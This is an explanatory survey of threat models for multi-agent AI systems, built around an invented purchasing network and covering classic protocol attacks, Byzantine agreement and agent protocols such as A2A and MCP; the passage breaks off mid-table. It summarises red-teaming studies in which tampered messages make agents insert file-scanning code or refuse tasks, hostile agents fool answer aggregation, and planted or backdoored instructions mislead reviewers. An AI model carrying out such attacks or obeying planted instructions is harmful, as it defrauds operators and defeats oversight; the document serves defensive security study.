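# Threat models for multi-agent AI systems

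## What a threat model for an agent system contains

A threat model is a written description of who might attack a system, what those attackers can do, and what must be protected from them. Engineers use it to choose defences. Readers need it to interpret a security claim, because the claim covers only the attackers described. Engineers have written threat models for ordinary software for decades. Systems of AI agents, in which programs built on AI models plan, use tools and hand work to each other, are newer, and their threat models use most of the same method.

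NIST, the US standards institute, invited public comment on agent security in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats and that existing security principles still apply to them but need adapting.

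### Agents and the parties around them

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model inside a loop. The model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. Software around the model turns its text into actions and the results back into text. A program that answers one question and stops has no loop, so it isn't an agent under this definition. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds that an agent keeps state from one turn to the next and can change things outside itself, both of which matter to an attacker.

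Put two or more agents where they can affect one another and the result is a multi-agent system. They may do so through messages or, as Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, points out, by altering an environment they share. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of such systems, count participants by whether others can address them separately, and ignore how many models there are underneath. Seven agents that run the same model are therefore seven participants. (They also share every flaw in that model. Engineers call this a common-mode failure: one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together.)

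The other terms are these:

- The substrate is the shared layer agents run on: identities, messages, memory, permissions, hosting and logs.
- A member is an agent that the system has admitted, whoever owns it. Its principal is the person or organisation for whom it acts.
- The operator configures and runs an agent or the substrate. The host controls the machines. A firm that rents its computers is an operator and has somebody else as its host.
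- An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to others.
- A supervisor is any person, program or agent with the power to approve, block, judge or stop other agents.

Usage in the literature varies, and "principal" is the worst offender: Yang and colleagues use it for the participating agents themselves.

### A purchasing network

An invented example will make the adversaries easier to compare. A manufacturer buys its parts through a network of agents. A supplier's agent joins a registry and submits an offer. The orchestrator sends the offer to seven reviewing agents, which read it, look for other information about the supplier, and vote. A supplier needs four votes to be selected. The orchestrator then prepares a payment, and a supervisor approves or refuses it.

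| Part | Who controls it | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven reviewing agents | The manufacturer | Read offers and vote on suppliers |
| Orchestrator | The manufacturer | Distributes offers, counts votes, prepares payments |
| Registry | The manufacturer, but outside suppliers' agents may join | Lists the admitted agents and their keys |
| Message relay | An outside messaging service | Carries every message between agents |
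| Hosting company | Itself | Owns the machines on which the manufacturer's agents run |
| Operator | An employee of the manufacturer | Writes the agents' instructions |
| Supervisor | The manufacturer's finance department | An AI agent that approves or refuses payments |

*Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* (Lampson, 1990) uses purchasing to explain integrity, the requirement that information changes only in proper ways. Ordering, receiving and payment each need a sign-off, and no one person may sign off two of them. The system writes a cheque only for an order that one person approved and another received, so fraud takes at least two people.

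*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes a hypothetical case in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the procurement agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action is recorded under the name of a trusted agent.

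### Secure against whom

Suppose the manufacturer's engineers announce that votes in this network are secure, because every vote carries a signature. Are they?

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) sets out a design of roughly this kind. The software that runs an agent signs what the agent produces, and a verifier checks both the signature and the chain of agents through which the task came. If someone at the relay swaps one vote for another, verification fails. But if a supplier hides an instruction in the text of an offer and a reviewing agent votes for the offer as a result, that vote still has a valid signature. The paper lists prevention of such attacks as out of scope. It also excludes attackers who hold the keys at both ends of an exchange, and it treats whoever admits parties to the registry as trusted.

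So the votes are secure against one attacker but vulnerable to another, and the engineers' announcement is neither true nor false until they name the attacker. Lampson wrote that "there can't be any absolute notion of a secure system", and he compared security to legality. An action is legal only under a particular body of law, and what is legal in Britain may be illegal in the United States.

Testing does not solve this problem. Cormac Herley notes, in a paper whose abstract Schneier reproduces in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. A year without a fraudulent payment could mean that the manufacturer's network is secure, or only that nobody tried to commit fraud.

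### The parts of a threat model

Yang and colleagues say that a threat model for a multi-agent system must state the adversary's position, capabilities and persistence, and the party and property being protected. Their list also needs to include how many adversaries there are, which parts of the system the design assumes are sound, and which attacks the design does not try to stop.

A threat model should say whom it protects, which is easy to forget because it seems obvious. The manufacturer wants money to go out only for orders that both the vote and the supervisor approved. A supplier in the same network wants to keep its prices from its rivals, which also have agents in the registry. Lampson sorts such requirements into secrecy, integrity, accountability and availability. These requirements can conflict. Detailed logs help the manufacturer find out who did what, but they also reveal every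 supplier's prices to anyone who reads them. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a substrate, lists many protected assets, including files, credentials, limited budgets and the records needed to explain an operation or recover from it. By that list, an attacker who wipes the logs or runs up an enormous computing bill has succeeded, even if every payment goes to the right supplier.

Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions an adversary can start from. An external adversary controls content or services outside the system, such as a supplier's website. A user-level adversary enters through an authorised interface, a member adversary controls one or more of the participating agents, and an infrastructure adversary controls a shared component, such as the relay or the orchestrator. Adversaries in the same position can have different capabilities. One attacker at the relay may only be able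 to read messages, while another can rewrite them. Encryption is not a complete defence against either attacker if that attacker can also block votes selectively.

An attacker's powers also include what they know. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) assumes an attacker who has the agent's full source code and default settings but no access to the host machine. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a study of a widely used open-source agent, considers attackers who plant content, attackers who distribute malicious plugins, and paying users who try to break out of their own compartment. None of the three can see the model's internals while it runs.

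Persistence is how long the attacker's influence lasts, which may be much longer than the attacker's presence. Chu divides attacks by time. Some end within a single call to the model, some last for a session, and some survive between sessions because the agent has written something to its memory. In the slowest group, the cause may lie in the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and have no effect until a trigger appears. If a reviewing agent reads a false reference in March and stores it, deleting the reference in April does not remove the stored copy, which can still affect the agent's vote in May.

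The number of hostile reviewers matters because the network votes. One hostile reviewer out of seven can be outvoted, but four win every time. Three are still a minority, but Yang and colleagues use this case to illustrate a group outside the classical guarantee for reaching agreement among unreliable members, which requires fewer than a third to be faulty. If all seven run the same model, an attacker who finds one weakness in it may be able to exploit it in every reviewer without having to recruit any.

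### What the design takes on trust

The trusted base consists of the parts whose failure would break the security claim. Including a part means that the design has no defense if that part fails. It isn't evidence that the part deserves confidence, though the word "trusted" misleads people into thinking so. Other things being equal, a smaller base is better.

Designers disagree about whether the AI model belongs in the trusted base. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* leaves the model out and compares it to a computer user who may fall for a phishing email. The operating system should stay secure whatever the user clicks on. Another review, *SoK* (2026), which covers attacks on agents' tools and autonomy, puts the model's weights and standing instructions inside the trusted base but treats the model's output as untrusted code. These two choices are consistent because one can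 assume that nobody tampered with the weights and still expect the model to obey a hostile sentence on a web page. The operating-system approach aims to keep the system secure even if somebody did tamper with the weights, whereas the *SoK* threat model assumes that nobody did.

Even designs that don't trust the model at all have to trust the people who set the rules. *AGENTCAP* (2026) places a gateway between agents and their tools and guarantees deterministically that no action reaches a tool unless it satisfies the configured policy. If the policy is too permissive, agents can still make payments they shouldn't without breaking that guarantee. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) has the same limit and explicitly excludes unsafe actions that the policy permits from its guarantee. *Agent libOS* trusts the host's operating system and the human who accepts an approval request.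 Its security claim would therefore not hold in the purchasing network if the hosting company were dishonest or the supervisor careless.

These choices change what a measured result means. *ATrust* (2026) reports that its defence cut the success rate of attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an older and small OpenAI model, from 50.19% to 3.61%. The attacker manipulates content that the agent's tools then retrieve, and the paper assumes that the user, the agent's provider and the companies behind the tools are all benign. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) also assumes the user is trustworthy, and describes the agent as "honest but vulnerable", but it assumes that outside tool providers are untrustworthy. The 3.61% figure was measured under the assumption that tool providers are benign, so applying it where they are untrustworthy would require new tests.

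Every threat model leaves some attackers out of scope, and it is legitimate to do so. Chu, for instance, leaves out people who use AI to write malware, and physical attacks on hardware. But a buyer who combines defences can go wrong by assuming that each one covers what the other leaves out. Suppose the manufacturer installs both the signing scheme and *ATrust*, and a supplier that runs an online price-lookup service plants instructions in its replies. The signing scheme's threat model leaves out planted instructions, and *ATrust* leaves out dishonest service providers. *ATrust* might well stop some of these attacks anyway, but the manufacturer would have no stated guarantee against this supplier.

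### Closed and open membership

Most early agents ran inside a single application. According to the *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026), the application's owner controlled the model, tools and permissions, and the trusted components were already known. Groups of agents can also be under central control. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) calls these groups closed ecosystems and notes that they assume trust between agents. Security work there mainly aims to stop errors from spreading and to limit resource use.

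In an open system, agents with different owners come and go, and Schroeder de Witt adds that their goals may conflict. Reid and colleagues describe a middle tier, federated governance, in which several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment and agree on its rules. It sits between singular governance, where one organisation governs every agent, and open environments, where no central authority exists. The deploying organisation has less control over the agents at each step from singular governance to open environments. The manufacturer can rewrite a reviewing agent's instructions or switch it off. It can expel a supplier's agent from the registry, but it can't inspect that agent's model and may have no good way to tell whether the same supplier comes back the next day under another name.

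Changing membership also undermines any claim that depends on the fraction of agents that are hostile. Suppose two of the seven reviewers (29%) are hostile. The manufacturer, short of reviewers, then opens the job to any registered agent, and the attacker enrols three more. Now five of the ten reviewers are hostile, although no honest agent has changed. Yang and colleagues conclude that membership is part of the system's security state, and that robustness claims of this kind are incomplete without an account of how the system admits and identifies its members. ASD's ACSC recommends a trusted registry that rejects any agent or key not on the list. This is sensible, but its protection depends on how agents get onto the list.

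The membership of a closed group can change even when one firm owns everything, because some agents create further agents to handle parts of a task. These new agents may inherit permissions from the agents that created them. A closed group isn't necessarily safe either, since its agents can still read a hostile document. The purchasing network is partly closed and partly open. The agents in its seven closed seats continually read what an open registry sends them, and the network faces all seven of the adversaries below.

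- A network attacker reads, alters, delays or replays messages on their way through the relay.
- Hostile agents hold some of the reviewing seats, vote as they please, and may tell different members different things.
- A compromised model behaves normally inside a reviewing agent until an offer contains the trigger that somebody planted in training.
- Hostile content, such as an instruction hidden in a supplier's brochure, misleads a reviewing agent that is otherwise working properly.
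- A malicious operator or host writes instructions that favour a friend's firm, or changes an agent's memory from the machine underneath.
- A Sybil attacker, one party behind many identities, registers forty supplier agents so that a single bidder looks like a competitive market.
- A compromised supervisor approves the fraudulent payment.

The next seven sections cover these adversaries in roughly the order researchers first described them, starting with the network attacker in 1978. Supervisors come last because AI models have only recently begun to do that job.

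## Network adversaries, from 1978 to agent protocols

The relay in the purchasing network raises an old problem: two machines have to identify each other over lines that neither of them controls. Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, set out protocols for doing this. They assumed an intruder with a computer on every communication path, who could copy messages, alter parts of them, replay them and send false ones. They granted that this might look extreme, but thought it the only safe view for anyone designing such a protocol. A designer rarely knows which path an attacker holds, and a protocol that withstands an intruder on all of them also withstands an intruder on one. (In the purchasing network the assumption isn't even extreme, since whoever controls the relay is on every path.)

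Needham and Schroeder also assumed that each party had a secure machine to compute on. They excluded traffic analysis, which means learning from who talks to whom, and when, without reading the messages. Both choices matter again when the parties are AI agents.

### The Dolev–Yao attacker

Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, gave this intruder a mathematical form, because they thought informal arguments for a protocol's security were prone to error. In the version that researchers use today, the attacker can do the following:

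- read any message on the network
- block a message, so that it never arrives
- replay an old message, whole or in part
- alter a message in transit
- forge new messages out of everything learned so far

The attacker can't break the cryptography, so an encrypted message is unreadable without the right key. Dolev and Yao also assumed that nobody could tamper with the public directory that lists everyone's keys.

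Their list also makes the attacker a legitimate user of the network, who can start conversations with other users and be contacted by them. Suppose A sends B a secret encrypted with B's public key, along with A's name in the clear, and B replies by encrypting the same secret with A's key. An attacker Z intercepts the first message, replaces A's name with Z's, and sends it on. B follows the protocol and returns the secret encrypted with Z's key, which Z can decrypt.

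Putting the sender's name inside the encrypted part fixes this. But when Dolev and Yao added a second layer of encryption to the repaired protocol, it became insecure again. Under the new rules, A strips two layers from any incoming message and sends back what is inside. So Z can wrap B's intercepted reply as a new message, send it to A, and get it back with one layer removed. After two rounds of this, Z has the secret.

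Dolev and Yao found efficient algorithms that decide whether a protocol is secure, but only for the simple classes of protocol they studied. *AutoTam* (2026) explains that the question becomes undecidable once participants can generate new unique values, which nearly all real protocols require, so automated provers use heuristics or check a bounded number of cases.

### Lowe's attack, message by message

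Needham and Schroeder warned in 1978 that protocols like theirs were prone to "extremely subtle errors" that normal operation was unlikely to reveal. In *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, Lowe (1995) found such an error in their public-key protocol.

The protocol relies on nonces, random numbers that a party generates for a single run. If both sides already have each other's public keys, three messages remain. A sends B its name and a nonce, encrypted for B. B returns that nonce with a new one, encrypted for A. A sends B's nonce back, encrypted for B. Only B could have read the first message and only A could have read the second, so each side should now know who the other is.

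The purchasing network's orchestrator corresponds to A, and the finance department's supervisor corresponds to B. The attacker is a registered supplier that can also intercept messages at the relay. The attack starts when the orchestrator opens an ordinary session with that supplier.

| Step | From | To | Contents | Encrypted for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Orchestrator | Supplier | Nonce 1, "orchestrator" | Supplier |
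| 2 | Supplier, posing as orchestrator | Supervisor | Nonce 1, "orchestrator" | Supervisor |
| 3 | Supervisor | Orchestrator, but the supplier intercepts it | Nonce 1, nonce 2 | Orchestrator |
| 4 | Supplier | Orchestrator | The message from step 3, unchanged | Orchestrator |
| 5 | Orchestrator | Supplier | Nonce 2 | Supplier |
| 6 | Supplier, posing as orchestrator | Supervisor | Nonce 2 | Supervisor |

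The supplier can't read the message it intercepts in step 3, so it forwards it to the orchestrator. The orchestrator expects a reply containing nonce 1 and a new nonce, and the message has that form, so in step 5 the orchestrator decrypts nonce 2 and sends it to the supplier. After step 6, the supervisor treats the session as one with the orchestrator. The supplier has both nonces and can attach them to later messages as proof of identity. In Lowe's example, B is a bank, and the intruder tells it to transfer £1000 out of A's account.

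The attack works without breaking any encryption, because the message in step 3 doesn't name its sender. In Lowe's repair, the supervisor sends its own name along with the two nonces. The orchestrator expects the supplier's name in step 4, so it would stop. Elsewhere in their paper, Needham and Schroeder insisted that a key server's reply must name the intended partner, and explained how an intruder could exploit a reply that didn't.

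In 1995, Lowe only conjectured that the repaired protocol was safe. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996), he used a program that searches a protocol's possible runs. It found the attack on the original protocol but no attack on a small system running the repaired version. Lowe then proved that this result holds for systems of any size. *Formalization of security* (2026) dates the extensive use of the Dolev–Yao model in formal verification from Lowe's discovery of the attack.

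### Tampering with messages between agents

An attacker who alters a message between conventional programs has to produce something the receiving program will parse and act on. Language-model agents read prose and will act on many different wordings. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as the main difference between the two cases. In its account, the attacker changes what a message means, and the change can pass for a legitimate task because messages between agents typically carry no cryptographic authentication.

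*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an attacker can achieve by tampering only with the messages sent to one agent. The attacker knows the group's task but not how the group is organized or which models it uses, and controls none of the agents. A separate language model reads the messages the other agents send to the victim, judges how well its previous instruction worked, and writes the next one. The victim's replies then spread the effects to the rest of the group.

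The groups were small (three or four agents in most layouts) and ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. Some attacks aimed at a specific wrong output, such as code with an added function that scans the user's file and directory names, and succeeded 40.7% to 98.5% of the time. They worked best on programming tasks, probably because the extra function left the requested code intact and gave the other agents little reason to object. Other attacks aimed to make the group refuse its task, and succeeded 63.8% to 99.3% of the time. Refusal is less surprising, since anyone at the relay can silence an agent by dropping its messages. In these attacks, though, one victim's refusal spread to the group's final answer.

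He and colleagues assumed that the attacker could intercept messages. They cited older work on eavesdropping and did not break into a protected channel, so their figures describe a network in which channel protection is missing or has already failed. Newer models might well resist better, but *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) suggests that attacks can improve too. It trains the attacking model to plan its changes to messages over several rounds and keep them inconspicuous.

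### Who talks to whom

Layout made a large difference to those results. On biology questions, in one of the two frameworks that He and colleagues tested, the targeted attack succeeded 93.1% of the time when the agents formed a chain and 40.7% when they formed a tree. An attacker therefore has reason to learn the layout. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (2026) gives two motives: the layout reveals which agents receive the most messages or connect the others, and it may be valuable intellectual property.

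Encryption doesn't hide from the relay which machines communicate with each other. If seven encrypted messages go to one address, and that address contacts the finance department shortly afterwards, anyone watching the traffic can guess which machine is the orchestrator without decrypting anything.

Recent research on agents has mostly studied a different route, in which the attacker infers the system's layout from text that has already been decrypted, so encrypting traffic doesn't prevent it either. The attacker in *WebWeaver* (2026) controls a single agent and infers the rest of the layout from the context in the messages that agent receives. Earlier attacks of this kind asked the other agents for their identifiers, which a keyword filter can catch. In *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection*, the attacker is an outsider whose crafted queries cause the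 system to leak intermediate outputs in its final answer. *Illusion* (2026) assumes that an ordered sequence of internal messages has already leaked, and proposes obfuscation that hides the layout while preserving the system's behaviour.

### Identity from a place in the workflow

Many agent frameworks identify an agent by its position and check no signature, so an attacker doesn't need to forge one. Whatever responds when the orchestrator calls the third reviewer is treated as the third reviewer. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, looked for this weakness in 147 recorded runs, or traces, from two benchmarks and found it in 77 (52.4%). In a typical case, a call fails, the software repeats it, and nothing checks that the second answer comes from the same place as the first. An attacker who could respond during the retry would inherit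 the identity of the agent or tool that failed.

These runs had no attacker, so 52.4% is the share of traces with an opening for impersonation, not the rate at which attacks would succeed. The figure also combines two situations. In the traces from SWE-Bench Lite, a software repair benchmark, a single agent did the work, so only a tool endpoint could be impersonated, and the share was 83.9%. In the traces from GAIA, a benchmark of general questions, one agent called another, and the share was 44.0%, which is the better guide to impersonation between agents. All 147 traces had received a perfect security score under the benchmark's own rubric, so such scores have little to do with identity.

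### What the agent protocols authenticate

Two open protocols now address part of this. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents hand tasks to each other, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data.

A2A relies on standard web mechanisms for identity. An early version of the A2A Protocol specification handled identity in the HTTP layer rather than in the messages themselves. It required HTTPS in production and recommended, but did not require, that clients check the server's certificate. AI Era's *A2A Protocol*, a summary of version 1.0, lists the same two rules, along with a requirement that servers authenticate every incoming request. Red Hat (2025) notes that the protocol does not cover how clients obtain their credentials.

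A client learns where to send those requests from an agent card, a file with the other agent's address, abilities and login requirements. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an attack called shadowing, in which a false card copies a trusted one and changes only the address. HTTPS is a weak defence here because the attacker's server may hold a valid certificate for its own address. Signing the card helps, and the documentation of the agent framework AG2 notes that the signature stays with the card through caches and registries, whereas HTTPS covers only one connection. Version 1.0 has rules for signing cards, but according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, operators must still decide whose signatures to trust and what to do when a check fails.

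Permissions are the larger gap. Under version 1.0 an agent can pause a task to ask for authorisation, and the request passes up the chain of delegation until it reaches someone who can decide. But AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) reports that the specification explicitly leaves undefined what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it.

Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and WorkOS (2026) confirms that this remains so in the July 2026 revision, which was current in September. A tool server that runs as a local process takes its credentials from its environment. For servers that use authorisation over HTTP, the specification sets rules for access tokens, the strings that prove a client's permission. A client must name the server for which it wants a token. The server must reject tokens issued for anyone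 else and must not pass them on.

The July revision added a check against what Descope calls mix-up attacks. An agent that deals with many servers also deals with many authorisation services, and a hostile one may try to get the agent to confuse it with an honest one. The agent now records which service it chose, compares that record with the issuer's name in the response, and stops if they differ. Like Lowe's 1995 repair, the check relies on including a name in the message. The protection is still incomplete because the specification only recommends that authorisation services include their names, though a later revision is expected to require it.

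In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested A2A, MCP and three other protocols against a Dolev–Yao attacker with extra powers, such as planting instructions in a tool's output. They assumed the transport was secure. Of 55 combinations of protocol and check, 35 produced a finding, 10 passed and 10 did not apply or went unchecked. A2A passed on message format, sessions, identity and capability attestation, which are most of what a 1983 analysis would have looked for. It failed on delegation, because one agent could pass on more authority than it had received, and on consent, credential revocation and audit records.

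Some of these results depend on the standard used to judge them. Zheng and colleagues describe those A2A failures as gaps in hardening, because the specification never promised the missing controls. They also tested software from before A2A 1.0 and the July revision of MCP, so individual findings may be out of date. However, AGNTCY's account of A2A 1.0 suggests that the gap around delegated permissions remains.

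### What this attacker forces on a design

Both ends of an exchange must prove who they are. Otherwise, an attacker can impersonate a reviewer to cast its vote, or impersonate the orchestrator to send the reviewer a false offer. The proof must rest on a key or credential, never on a role description or a position in the workflow, and the software must check it again on every retry. The proof must also name both parties to prevent Lowe's attack.

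Authenticating each connection isn't enough when a message passes through a relay. A reviewing agent may have an HTTPS connection to the relay, and the relay another to the orchestrator, but the relay itself holds the reviewer's vote in plain text. The reviewer therefore has to sign the vote itself. Needham and Schroeder also wanted signatures because they convince third parties. The recipient can't alter a signed text undetected, and the sender can't credibly disown it. They recognized that somebody must keep a record of old public keys and of when each one changed. Without that record, nobody can settle a dispute about last year's votes.

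A signature remains valid as a message ages, so an attacker can replay a reviewer's signed "approve" vote from March in May unless something in it shows its age. *Authentication Revisited* recounts how Denning and Sacco found a similar weakness in one of the 1978 protocols. An attacker who obtained a single session key and copied one message could pose as its originator indefinitely. Nonces prevent replay when both parties are online, but agents often leave tasks in a queue, which is more like mail. Needham and Schroeder proposed timestamps for mail. The recipient keeps a register of senders and times, and rejects any message that is already in the register or older than a fixed limit. In the purchasing network, the signed vote should also name the offer and the round of voting, so that nobody can reuse it for another purchase on the same afternoon.

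The last constraint is harder to meet. It rarely arose in 1978, when programs mostly forwarded messages unchanged, but agents rewrite them. Suppose the orchestrator condenses seven signed reviews into one paragraph for the supervisor. A signature covers an exact text, so none of the seven signatures applies to the paragraph. The orchestrator can sign it, but that proves only that the orchestrator wrote it. Yang and colleagues describe the general pattern in *SoK*: each exchange is valid, but in translating, summarising or delegating, the system loses track of the origin or authority that a later decision depends on.

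So agents have to pass on provenance with the content. The orchestrator can attach the seven signed reviews, or fingerprints the supervisor can use to look them up, and mark which claims came from a supplier's own brochure. The supervisor can then verify who wrote the reviews, but somebody still has to read the originals to find out whether the summary is fair.

### Beyond the reach of cryptography

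Since an attacker at the relay can block even signed votes, a design must not treat silence as consent. If the supervisor paid unless a reviewer objected, the attacker would only have to drop the objections. If four signed approvals are required, the same attack only delays the payment, which costs money but doesn't send it to the wrong supplier.

A key shows only that a message came from its holder, which is less than people tend to assume. The holder may be a member that lies, one of forty identities that a single party registered with valid keys, or a machine whose owner has copied the key. The Agent Network Protocol has the strongest built-in security of the five protocols Zheng and colleagues examined, with cryptographic identities and end-to-end encryption. It still failed three of four checks when combined with MCP, and they summed up the problem as "identity ≠ content safety".

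Suppose four reviewers state that a supplier delivered its last order on time, when it never delivered the order. Their votes are fresh and every signature verifies, so the payment goes through. Afterwards, the manufacturer can at least use the signatures to identify which four agents to investigate.

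## Hostile agents inside the group, from the Byzantine generals to language models

A member with a valid key can lie, and it can tell different lies to different members. Suppose a hostile reviewer tells three colleagues that it approves a supplier and tells the other three that it rejects the supplier. Every colleague holds a genuine message from a known sender, but they disagree about how the vote went.

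Engineers encountered this problem in the late 1970s, in a NASA-sponsored project to build one reliable system out of several computers, some of which might fail. People generally assumed that three computers could tolerate one faulty one. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that one faulty computer can defeat any traditional three-computer algorithm by sending inconsistent information to the other two.

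### The Byzantine generals

Lamport, Shostak and Pease retold this result as a story about an army in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), which Lamport later said they wrote mainly to give the problem its new name. Several divisions surround a city, and their generals can communicate only by messenger. Some generals are traitors and may do anything, so engineers now use "Byzantine" to describe any member of a system that may behave this way. The loyal generals must all settle on the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one. Lamport and colleagues didn't try to define a bad plan because they found it hard to do precisely.

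They reduced the problem to a single commander who sends an order to his lieutenants, with two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

If each general takes a turn as commander and sends out his own opinion, all the loyal generals end up with the same list of opinions and can apply the same majority rule to it.

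With three generals, one traitor and unsigned messages, no method can guarantee that loyal lieutenants all take the same action and obey a loyal commander. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 would see the same messages whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, so he has to attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who hears "retreat" from the commander has to retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 tells him. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

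The result extends to larger armies, which need at least 3f + 1 generals to withstand f traitors. Suppose some method let 3f generals withstand f traitors. Three generals could then each simulate a third of that army, and a single traitor among the three would control f of the simulated generals. The method would protect the other two from him, which is impossible.

Four generals are enough to reach agreement despite one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard from the commander, then takes the majority of the three reports he has. If a lieutenant is the traitor, the loyal ones still have two true reports against one false one. If the commander is the traitor and sends three different orders, all three lieutenants compare the same three reports and reach the same result. Larger groups need more rounds of relaying, and the number of messages grows quickly. Seven generals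 with two traitors need 156 messages to share one general's opinion, or 1,092 to share all seven.

Lamport and colleagues showed that an army still needs 3f + 1 generals to tolerate f traitors even if the loyal lieutenants only have to agree approximately, such as by attacking within ten minutes of one another.

### What signatures change, and what delay takes back

The three-general argument fails when messages are signed, because Lieutenant 2 can no longer forge an order from the commander. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can compare them and fall back on a default. Lamport and colleagues found that unforgeable messages make the commander's problem solvable for any number of traitors. Pease and colleagues say that 2f + 1 members are enough to tolerate f traitors when the members use digital signatures. A majority vote needs at least that many anyway, because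 the honest members must outnumber the traitors.

These results assume that members can tell when somebody has failed to send a message. On the internet they often can't, since a silent member may be hostile or may just have a slow connection. If a system expels members for being slow, an attacker can delay an honest machine until the others exclude it. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, point out that this is generally easier than taking the machine over.

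Their own design keeps several copies of a service in agreement and doesn't rely on timing for correctness. It uses signatures, but it still needs 3f + 1 copies to tolerate f hostile ones. With n copies, f may never answer, so the system must be able to proceed after n − f replies. But the f silent copies may be honest and merely slow, in which case f of the replies received may be hostile. For honest replies to outnumber hostile ones, n − 2f must be greater than f, so n must be greater than 3f.

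If two of the seven reviewers are hostile, the system can act on five replies, at least three of which are honest. If three are hostile, it can count on receiving only four replies, and three of those may be hostile.

| Conditions | Members needed for f traitors | Traitors that seven reviewers can tolerate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsigned messages, known limit on delay | 3f + 1 | 2 |
| Signed messages, known limit on delay, majority vote | 2f + 1 | 3 |
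| Signed messages, no known limit on delay | 3f + 1 | 2 |

In the purchasing network, the reviewers send their votes to an orchestrator, so they don't have to agree among themselves. If the orchestrator is sound and requires four signed approvals, three hostile reviewers can't select a supplier without an honest reviewer's vote. The stricter bound applies if the manufacturer stops trusting the orchestrator and has the reviewers count the votes themselves.

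All of this mathematics assumes that f is fixed, that honest members stay honest, and that anyone can check whether two answers are the same. All three assumptions are doubtful when the members are language-model agents.

### Answers that never match exactly

In Castro and Liskov's system, a client accepts a result once f + 1 copies have returned it, since at least one of those copies must be honest. This works because the copies are deterministic, meaning the same request in the same state always produces the same reply. But two honest reviewing agents will describe the same supplier in different words, so somebody has to decide which answers count as agreeing.

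*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) tested how well such decisions hold up against hostile members. A manager agent split each task into parts, gave each part to a group of ten agents, and combined their answers. In one group, two of the ten were hostile and could coordinate. The attacker drafted false answers with a language model, tried them on its own imitation of the manager, had the same model criticise the result, and revised the drafts for up to 15 rounds. The tests covered 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news.

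Two hostile agents out of ten is within the classical bound, which allows three. Even so, the attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time against existing ways of combining answers when the attacker knew the honest answers, the combining rule and the manager's model. An attacker who knew none of these still made the manager's summary wrong on news tasks 61% of the time, and obtained a specific false answer 49% of the time. The vulnerable methods included a Byzantine-style one, CP-WBFT, which picks the answer with the highest confidence score. In one version, each agent reports its own confidence, so a hostile agent can overstate it.

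Wang and colleagues propose a replacement called SecMAS. It turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measures how similar every pair of answers is, and scores each answer by its similarity to its closest neighbours. In a group of m agents, it counts m − f − 2 neighbours, which is six when m is ten and f is two. It then selects the highest-scoring answer. Attack success fell to nearly zero, even when the attacker tailored its answers to the rule.

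The guarantee behind SecMAS requires more than 2f + 1 agents, where f is the number of traitors, so with seven reviewers it covers two traitors but not three. It also requires an upper limit on f in advance, and honest answers that cluster around one true answer. The guarantee limits how far the chosen answer can be from the truth, but with ten agents and two traitors, that answer may be about ten times as far from the truth as the honest answers are. The false answers in the tests differed substantially from the true ones. A hostile reviewer who copies an honest review and changes one digit of a bank account number would stay very close to the honest cluster, and SecMAS could choose that review without violating the guarantee.

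### Chains of delegation

In many groups of agents, one agent does part of a task and passes the rest to another without any vote, so a single hostile member can control everything that comes after it.

Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, tested teams of four agents on tasks that required information held by several of them. Each agent decided for itself what to do and whom to ask next. One agent, chosen at random, was hostile. The table gives results for gpt-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model that solved 91% of the tasks when no agent was hostile. The table covers only the runs in which the task reached the hostile agent, about 70% of the total.

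| What the hostile agent did | Result |
| --- | --- |
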